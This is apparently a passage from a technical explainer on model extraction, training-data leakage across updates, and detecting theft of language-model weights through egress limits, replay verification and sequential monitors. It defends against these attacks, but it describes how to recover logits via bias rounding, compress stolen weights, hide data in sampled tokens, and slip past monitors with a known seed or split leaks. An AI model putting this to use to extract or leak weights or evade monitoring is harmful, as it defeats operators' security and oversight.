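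In exact arithmetic, this reveals only the gaps between scores, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which token wins. Chen and Gong (2026) found in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding reveals the scores themselves. Computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so whether two adjusted scores round to a tie depends on their size as well as the gap. Under stated conditions, the method recovered a pair of scores exactly in at most 52 requests. An adaptive version worked on all 128 test inputs in each of vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, another serving engine. In a separate test on a small model, tokens alone were enough to recover the last layer, a 512-by-64 matrix, up to a change of basis.

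Chen and Gong also tested a fix that subtracts the largest score from all the others before applying the customer's adjustments. This removed the extra leak in controlled tests and didn't change which tokens the model picked. The fix has almost no downside for honest users, but it still reveals the gaps between scores.

**One probability and a clock.** Ellis and colleagues assumed the restricted API that is now common. Their attack, NightVision, samples answers to unusual prompts until the same few thousand tokens have appeared after many of them, then applies the rank argument to those tokens' log probabilities. It estimates the number of layers from the time the model takes to process long prompts:

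time ≈ *α* + *β* · *L* · *n*² · *d*

Here *L* is the number of layers, *n* is the prompt length and *d* is the width. The values of *α* and *β* come from timing open models. On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23 per cent on average and exactly right for four. Given an accurate width, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53 per cent for models with at least three billion weights.

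The attack typically used about 400 billion tokens per model. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, an attacker would pay $400,000 for a rough description of the architecture and get none of the weights. The researchers did not test any commercial service or any model with more than 30 billion weights. An operator who wants to protect the weights should worry much more about an intruder copying them from a server.

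### Comparing answers before and after an update

When a model trains on a piece of text, that text usually becomes more probable. Someone who can query the model before and after an update can look for the text whose probability has risen most.

In *Updates-Leak* (2019), Salem and colleagues studied what updates to image classifiers reveal about the new training data. They sent the same images to the model before and after an update, then trained a separate network to infer information about the new data from how the answers changed. Two of their attacks targeted updates containing a single image, to infer its label or reconstruct it. The other two targeted larger updates, to estimate the mix of labels or reconstruct the images.

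Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, did the same for text. For a phrase made up of tokens *t*₁ to *tₙ*, they calculate

*D* = Σ*ᵢ* [ *p*_new(*tᵢ* | earlier tokens) − *p*_old(*tᵢ* | earlier tokens) ]

Each term is at most 1, so a five-token phrase can score at most 5. A search program builds phrases one token at a time and keeps those with the highest scores. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the new data in advance.

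In one test, the researchers trained a model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with 940 messages from a newsgroup on Middle Eastern politics. Starting from the word "Turkey", the search ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second, although the phrase occurred only six times in the new data. A search that used only the updated model didn't rank it in the top 10,000. In other tests, the researchers planted invented phrases in the training data and recovered some that made up as little as 0.0001 per cent of it. Phrases made of rare words were the easiest to recover.

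Deletion can cause the same leak in reverse. If an operator retrains a model to remove a user's data at their request, anyone who can compare the old and new versions can look for outputs that became less probable.

These experiments used small models and gave the attacker the probability of every token in both versions, which few APIs offer today. But when an operator fine-tunes a public model, everyone has full access to the old version. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack for this situation that checks whether a given text was in the fine-tuning data. The attacker trains a detector once on public models and can then use it on others, but the detector still needs the scores of all tokens from both versions.

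In *Timing is Everything*, Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026) go further by trying to detect when a text entered or left the training data. They put three small language models through 80 updates, each of which added and removed between 0.5 and 1 per cent of the data. Their attacker already has the text and records how confidently each version of the model classifies it. In an example with Pythia-70M, confidence settled quickly after the text entered the training data but kept fluctuating after it left. Methods that compared only neighbouring versions mistook these fluctuations for new updates. A detector trained on the whole sequence was substantially more accurate.

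The dates themselves can be sensitive. Fu and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot about an illness for a few months. An attacker who can tell when those questions entered and left the training data learns roughly when the person was ill.

### Update size and frequency

Larger updates make it harder to pick out one person's data, but the benefit depends on how the operator trains the model. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues planted a phrase at a rate of one token in 100,000 and mixed in different amounts of ordinary data. When they retrained the model from scratch, the phrase scored about 3.04 whether they added no ordinary data or doubled the dataset. When they continued training an existing model, as online learning does, the score fell only from 3.56 to 3.27 as the extra data grew from 20 to 100 per cent of the original, though it fell much further for some real phrases.

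Another round of training helped more. When the researchers trained the model on other data after the planted phrase and let the attacker query only the final version, the score fell from 3.27 to 0.26. An operator can get a similar benefit by training often but releasing only some checkpoints.

Frequent releases also let an attacker compare more versions of the model and date conversations more precisely. If releases come every five hours, an attacker who sees the answers change can date a conversation to within about five hours. With weekly releases, the attacker learns only the week, and can't detect data that is added and removed between two releases.

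A conversation of 2,000 tokens makes up a millionth of an update with two billion tokens, but a thousandth of an update with two million. A small company, or an adapter trained on one customer's data, is therefore likely to be more exposed than a service the size of Cursor. Reinforcement learning may also leak less than these studies suggest, though none of them tested whether it does. It trains the model on its own answers and a reward, whereas the studies trained models to reproduce or classify the private text directly.

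### How distillation differs

In distillation, a developer collects another model's answers and trains their own model to imitate them. The new model can approach the original's performance on the subjects those answers cover, but it doesn't contain the original's weights and often differs in size or architecture.

Distillation needs only plain text, so hiding probabilities and removing score adjustments don't prevent it, although full probabilities can make it more efficient. It also looks like heavy ordinary use, whereas the attacks on the last layer require unusual prompts or settings. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether weight extraction adds much to the threat from distillation. For a competitor who wants a useful product today, distillation is the better method, because a last layer can't answer questions by itself.

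In an investigation, a rival model that answers like the original isn't good evidence that someone stole the weights, because distillation can produce the same similarity. The models' scores can help tell the two apart. An unmodified stolen copy produces scores on the same ellipsoid as the original, while a distilled model has its own. This test needs access to the suspect model's probabilities, and fine-tuning a stolen copy can defeat it.

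### What each limit costs honest users

**Restricting score adjustments** best protects the last layer. Customers use these adjustments to keep answers in a fixed format or to favour certain words. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing them with a list of forbidden tokens, which stops their attack but lets customers only ban words, not favour them. A milder rule is to allow either adjustments or probabilities in a request, but not both. That raises the cost of extracting a matrix about tenfold, for example from $2,000 to $20,000, which wouldn't deter a large company.

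**Withholding probabilities** protects the last layer and the data in updates, but customers lose a way to judge how certain the model is and to detect unannounced changes. Returning only the few most likely tokens is a reasonable compromise. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that it reduced the leak from updates without making the answers worse. An operator could also return probabilities from a version it updates monthly and only text from the version that learns every few hours.

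**Rounding** is less reliable. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) tested it on simple classifiers. Rounding to three or four decimal places severely weakened the attack on some classifiers, but the attack still worked well on others with only two or three places. In a language model, rounding to three places turns every probability below 0.0005 into zero. Customers who compare unlikely answers would lose the numbers they need. An attacker who can adjust token scores could still raise any token above the threshold.

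Adding random noise has a similar drawback. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but the width was still visible when the noise was as large as the scores. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 typically distorts the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by a factor of about four, so the probabilities would be almost useless to customers long before the noise hid the width.

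**Rate limits** barely affect ordinary users and are very effective against attacks that need many requests. NightVision's 400 billion tokens correspond to roughly ten billion requests, which would take almost two years at 10,000 a minute. The 2024 attack on gpt-3.5-turbo's matrix needed up to 400 million requests, which would take 28 days at the same rate. An attacker with 100 accounts could finish the 2024 attack in about seven hours, so the operator would have to recognise accounts that work together. This requires keeping and comparing records of what customers send, which reduces their privacy.

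**Larger, less frequent updates** mean training on older data, so the model improves more slowly and users wait longer for corrections.

**Differential privacy** is the only option here with a mathematical guarantee. The operator clips each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total before updating the weights. For any two datasets that differ in one example, and any set of possible models *S*, the training method must satisfy

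P(result in *S* with the example) ≤ *e*^*ε* · P(result in *S* without it) + *δ*

A small *ε* means the finished model reveals little about whether the example was in the training data. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested *ε* = 5 and *ε* = 111 on a dataset of about 900,000 tokens. Their search failed to find the planted phrase in both cases, but the model's accuracy at predicting the next word fell from about 23 per cent to 12 and 13 per cent. The guarantee at *ε* = 111 is also meaningless, since *e*¹¹¹ is about 10⁴⁸. A service with far more data should lose less accuracy, because the same noise has less effect on the average of a larger batch.

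The guarantee weakens when one person contributes several examples. If *ε* is 1 for a single conversation, it is 20 for a user with 20 conversations in the update. The cap on examples per account that limits poisoning therefore also strengthens this protection. Operators can reduce the harm further by removing names, passwords and other identifying details before training, because a model can't reveal a password that was never in its training data. However, the filters that remove these details miss some secrets and occasionally delete useful text.

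## Slowing and detecting the copying of weights out of a server

Once an intruder controls an inference server and can read the model's weights in its memory, authenticating management commands and encrypting the checkpoint on disk no longer help. But the intruder still has to move the weights out of the data centre, and the operator can make that slow and hard to hide.

### Why size helps the defender

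A password is so short that no limit on traffic can stop it from leaving. A frontier model's weights can take up a terabyte (TB), or 1,000 GB. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy that much in about 13 minutes. If the operator limits egress, the data leaving its servers, to 8 GB a day, the copy takes

1,000 GB ÷ 8 GB per day = 125 days

This assumes that the thief uses the whole allowance and leaves nothing for customers. A thief who takes only a tenth of it, to stay hidden in normal traffic, needs more than three years.

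A limit on outgoing data is useful mainly because it works without recognising the attack. If only 8 GB leaves the data centre in a day, nobody can have stolen more than that over the network that day, whichever flaw they exploited. Counting bytes is also much simpler than serving a model, so the device that does it can run very little software, which leaves few flaws for an attacker to exploit. The device should be separate from the servers it limits, so that an intruder on those servers can't reconfigure it, and it should count all outgoing data, including logs and backups.

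A limit only delays the theft, so its value depends on how soon someone notices the intruder. With a 1 per cent chance of detection each day, an intruder has a 28 per cent chance of going undetected for 125 days, but a 91 per cent chance of going undetected for nine.

### Compressing the stolen weights

A thief who compresses the weights before copying them out might need only nine days. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves can compress a model much further than operators do. An operator has to run the compressed model for every request, while a thief can repair it after the theft.

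Their method splits each layer's weights into small groups and builds a codebook of typical groups. For each group, the compressed file stores little more than the number of the closest codebook entry. The method then compresses the remaining error in the same way, up to four times. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights and trains the model briefly to restore its quality. For Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, this training used a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the original training data.

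The table shows how this would change the 125 days if the terabyte holds 16-bit weights. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Model tested | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | Days to copy 1 TB at 8 GB a day | MMLU score, original → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 16 | 56.5 → 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 9 | 56.5 → 54.9 |
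| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 27.6-fold | 4.5 | 56.5 → 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 24 | 70.5 → 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 18 | 70.5 → 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 10.5-fold | 12 | 70.5 → 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at a 14-fold reduction, which Brown and colleagues round up to 16-fold. At a 10.5-fold reduction, the larger model lost almost half of its margin over guessing. But it received only a twentieth as much repair training, so these results don't show whether large models are harder to compress.

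Brown and colleagues report reductions of 16-fold to 100-fold "with minimal trade-offs". A 100-fold reduction would cut the 125 days to 30 hours, but the evidence for it is weaker. For Llama-3-70B, the researchers measured only the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights. This error stayed low even at 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction, but they didn't test whether the compressed model could still answer questions. Squared error is also a poor guide to quality, because if a model's weights are all small, the error stays low even when every weight is replaced with zero. An operator should plan for a 14-fold reduction and treat 100-fold as possible.

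Many operators already store weights in 8 or 4 bits to save memory. A terabyte holds twice as many 8-bit weights as 16-bit weights, so the same method would shrink a terabyte of 8-bit weights about sevenfold.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make theft harder by fine-tuning a model to resist compression, but this raised the thief's costs by only 3 to 10 per cent. They also tried regularly changing how the weights are written, without changing the model's answers, to stop a thief from combining fragments stolen on different days. They found that a thief could easily undo this for a single layer, but that recovering a whole model was much harder.

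Their most promising idea is a hidden mark in the weights that records the server and the time. If a stolen copy turns up, investigators can use the mark to find where it leaked, though the mark doesn't slow the theft. Adding the mark takes a tenth of a second, and it remained after fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens. That is far less training than the billion tokens used to repair the compressed model, and the researchers didn't test deliberate removal. An operator who marks each server's copy also needs a separate approved fingerprint for each server.

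### Limits and growing traffic

The main objection to egress limits is that a popular service has to send out a lot of data. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text, or 30 KB, a day. A daily limit of 8 GB is then enough for about 267,000 users. A hundred million users would need 3,000 GB a day, and a thief who could use all of that traffic could copy out a terabyte in eight hours. Egress limits therefore protect less as use grows, unless the models grow too.

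Images, sound and video make this much worse. Brown and colleagues estimate the time a theft would take as

days = (size of the weights after compression) / (accounts × data per account per day × hidden share)

The times below are based on the assumptions that the model has 1.8 trillion weights, the thief has 200,000 accounts, and a tenth of what those accounts receive contains hidden data.

| What each account receives daily | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
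|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Also one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Also 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The number of accounts and the hidden share are guesses, but the differences between the rows are so large that they would remain even if either guess were far off. An operator can avoid most of the problem by producing images, speech and video on separate machines. The limit on data leaving the language model's servers then has to allow only for text, which doesn't need to include users' prompts or the model's hidden reasoning.

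The operator can also compress the text. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) use a small language model to predict each token of an answer, so that predictable tokens take up almost no space. With adapters trained on particular topics, this shrank answers to about a tenth of the size of their tokens. A gateway beyond the point where the limit applies holds the same small model and restores the text. An 8 GB limit could then serve at least 2.7 million users. However, both machines must calculate exactly the same probabilities, because a single rounding difference can ruin the rest of an answer.

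In their most extreme version, the strong model only answers ten yes-or-no questions from the small model, so just ten bits leave the server. The small model then revises its own answer. On programming tasks that only stronger models had solved, it corrected 37.9 per cent of its failures this way. But it corrected 36.4 per cent when it answered its own questions, so the strong model contributed little. The strong model also had the correct solution, which it wouldn't have in real use.

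Anthropic is the clearest example of a large laboratory using such limits. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which take advantage of the weights' large size to make them harder to steal. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that copying a model undetected would be very difficult, even for someone who had otherwise broken deep into its systems. The announcement gives no figure for the limits. The work also required the company to learn how data left its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to other threats.

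OpenAI's statements are less specific. *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk* (Babu, 2025) reports that the company relies on "egress controls" among other measures, which could mean a limit on how much data can leave or only on where it can go. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists restricted network access and stronger encryption of weights, but no limit on bandwidth.

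### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A strict limit forces the thief to hide the weights in the model's answers, which the operator can't block. When several words would fit, the choice between them can carry information. The thief could control those choices from the server, and an accomplice with an ordinary account could decode the answers. The text would look normal, so a filter that searches for gibberish or long strings of numbers wouldn't catch it.

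Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, limit this channel by replaying requests on a trusted reference, the same check that detects altered models. Once the seed is fixed, an honest server has no choice of token except at the few positions where rounding could decide a near tie. If the checker would accept *k* tokens at some position, the thief's choice there carries at most log₂ *k* bits. A whole answer therefore carries at most

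log₂ *k*₁ + log₂ *k*₂ + … + log₂ *kₙ*

A thief can send no information at a position with only one acceptable token, and one bit at a position with two. If 2 per cent of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the thief can send an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 17 bits if any token in the vocabulary were acceptable.

The researchers define security through a game. The attacker controls the server and receives *n* random bits, which stand in for the weights. The attacker then writes an answer, and wins if the checker doesn't flag it and an accomplice who sees only the answer and the seed recovers all *n* bits. The checker is (*α*, *ε*)-secure if it flags honest answers with probability at most *α* and no attacker wins with probability above 2⁻ⁿ + *ε*, where 2⁻ⁿ is the chance of guessing the bits. Because the limit comes from counting acceptable answers,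 it holds for every way of hiding data, known or unknown.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The machine that replays requests is honest and doesn't leak the weights itself.
- A log that the intruder can't alter records every request, answer and seed, and no answer leaves without a matching request.
- The intruder can't predict or influence which answers the operator will replay.
- The intruder can't choose the seed, because the choice of seed could itself carry a message.
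- Nothing else about the answers, such as their timing, carries information.

In the researchers' own threat model, outside accomplices can set the seed, which conflicts with the fourth assumption. The researchers recommend that operators not let users set the seed.

The check was tested on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. With the check, hidden data could make up less than 0.5 per cent of the information in Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 per cent per token. A service that sends a terabyte a day could in theory leak a terabyte in one day without the check, but would need more than 200 days with it.

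Checking takes little computation because the operator replays only a small random sample of messages. If 1 per cent of messages carry stolen data, a sample of 12,460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least 100 that do. A service that sends 1,000 GB a day in 2 KB messages sends 500 million, so the sample is about one in 40,000 of a day's messages. The largest cost is probably a second, well-protected set of machines and a log that an intruder can't change.

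In practice, the slowdown is less than 200-fold, because that figure compares the thief with one who sends arbitrary tokens, and the resulting gibberish would be easy to notice. Compared with methods cited by Brown and colleagues that hide up to five bits per word in normal-looking text, the slowdown is roughly 45-fold. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that the 200-fold figure itself falls to between 60 and 118 when the attacker also chooses the prompts. Compression helps the thief here too. The table combines the defences, using the original 200-fold figure.

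| Defence | Uncompressed | Compressed 14-fold | Compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with 1,000 GB of answers a day | 1 day | 1.7 hours | 14 minutes |
| Egress limit of 8 GB a day | 125 days | 9 days | 30 hours |
| Replay, with 1,000 GB of answers a day | 200 days | 14 days | 2 days |
| Both | 68 years | 5 years | 8 months |

Neither defence alone is enough against a thief who compresses the weights well, but together they are strong, provided that all outgoing data is text that the operator can replay. Compressing the answers weakens this protection somewhat, because if ten times as many tokens fit within the same limit, up to ten times as much hidden data can fit too.

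### Adding up weak evidence

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent per token, an honest answer of 500 tokens has a 5 per cent chance of setting off an alarm. Staff can't investigate that many alarms, so they need to combine many weak signs without letting the errors accumulate. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) does this with an e-process, a running score of the evidence that a server is leaking weights.

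The score starts at 1. After each response, the monitor multiplies it by a factor that is above 1 if the response looks suspicious and below 1 if it doesn't. On an honest server, the factor must average no more than 1. The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It may rise for a while, but by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*, however many responses the monitor checks. Staff can therefore check the score after every response for years, whereas checking an ordinary statistical test that often would produce repeated false alarms.

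Suppose a suspicious mismatch normally occurs in 1 per cent of responses, and in 2 per cent during an attack. A mismatch is twice as likely under attack, so it multiplies the score by 2. A response without one multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. On an honest server, the average factor is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

During an attack, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of

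0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039

per response. For a false-alarm risk of one in a million, the score has to reach a million, whose natural logarithm is 13.8. That takes about 13.8/0.0039, or 3,500 responses on average. The table gives the same calculation for other attacks.

| Responses with a mismatch during the attack | Average wait, false-alarm risk of 1 in 100 | Average wait, false-alarm risk of 1 in a million |
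|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 4,200 responses | 12,600 responses |
| 2% | 1,200 | 3,500 |
| 5% | 110 | 330 |
| 10% | 32 | 96 |

Making false alarms 10,000 times rarer only triples the time needed to detect an attack, because the score grows exponentially during one. If each of an operator's 10,000 servers has a one-in-a-million risk of a false alarm, the chance that any of them ever raises one is at most 1 per cent.

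The table assumes that the rate of mismatches during an attack is known. With factors chosen for a rate of 2 per cent, the score would tend to shrink during an attack that caused mismatches in fewer than about 1.4 per cent of responses. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore adjust the factors as responses come in. The guarantee still holds because they use only earlier responses to make each adjustment.

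Between 41 and 87 per cent of honest responses contained at least one token that differed from the replay, so a mismatch alone is weak grounds for suspicion. Because rounding mostly changes the token when the top candidates are nearly tied, the monitor also considers how far ahead the expected token was. It keeps a separate score for each of seven margins and averages them.

The researchers tested two attackers on four models, drawing 1,000 streams of 250 responses for each setting. An attacker who doesn't know the seed can't tell which token the replay will produce, so rounding can't explain some of the changes. An attacker who knows the seed can keep to near ties, but sends less data. The threshold was 200, which limits the overall risk of a false alarm to 1 per cent, including the risk of a calibration error.

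| Model | Without the seed: median wait for an alarm | With the seed, slowest setting: streams caught | Middle setting | Fastest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 responses | 0% | 45.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor caught every stream from the attacker without the seed and raised no false alarms on honest streams. The researchers also tried a simpler rule, based on the 2025 method, that raises an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. It flagged nearly all honest streams but none from the attacker without the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine the results for single tokens, so this rule's failure doesn't affect their limit on hidden data.

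Attackers who know the seed are the serious problem. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the fastest of them sent 0.03 bits per token without detection. If a server produced 1,000 GB of text a day, leaking a terabyte of weights at that rate would take over three years, but compressing the weights 14-fold would cut this to about three months. Operators therefore have good reason to keep the seed away from the inference server, for example by choosing the tokens on a separate machine. Withholding log probabilities would also have blocked the decoding used in these tests, though a slower encoding might not need them.

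An operator could probably detect slower attacks than the researchers did by calibrating on more data. The researchers measured normal behaviour on 125 responses per model and used a cautious upper estimate of how often each kind of mismatch occurs, so a kind that never appeared still counted as normal in up to 5.6 per cent of responses. With 10,000 responses, that limit would fall to 0.07 per cent.

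The guarantee also requires that calibration and monitoring use the same model, hardware, software and mix of prompts, and that the server was free of intruders during calibration. If the intruder was already active then, the monitor's baseline would include the theft. An operator who updates the model every five hours would have to recalibrate each time. A new customer with unusual requests could set off a false alarm. An attacker who chooses prompts with many near ties could hide more easily.

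### Other ways out

Replay and the e-process examine only a model's answers, so they can't detect a thief who copies a backup from another storage system. If the backup is encrypted, the thief also needs the key, but at 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or a few dozen answers. Neither an egress limit nor a monitor would be likely to stop so small a leak. The keys to backups should therefore never be on a server that answers customers.

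An employee with valid credentials can send a checkpoint to outside storage. An egress limit slows this only if it counts the upload together with all other outbound traffic, so operators also need rules such as requiring a second person's approval. Someone with access to the building can carry out a terabyte on a pocket-sized drive, which no network control will detect.

A thief who controls many servers can also split the weights among them. If 10,000 servers each leak a different, equal share of 1 TB of weights, each has to send only 100 MB, which takes 18 minutes under a separate limit of 8 GB a day for each server. The limit therefore has to cover the total traffic from the whole data centre, or from all of them if the owner has several. The operator can also keep one e-process for the whole fleet alongside those for single servers, since a small rise in mismatches across 10,000 machines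 shows up much sooner in the combined stream. But 18 minutes may still be too short for anyone to respond, so the combined limit should cut off traffic automatically.
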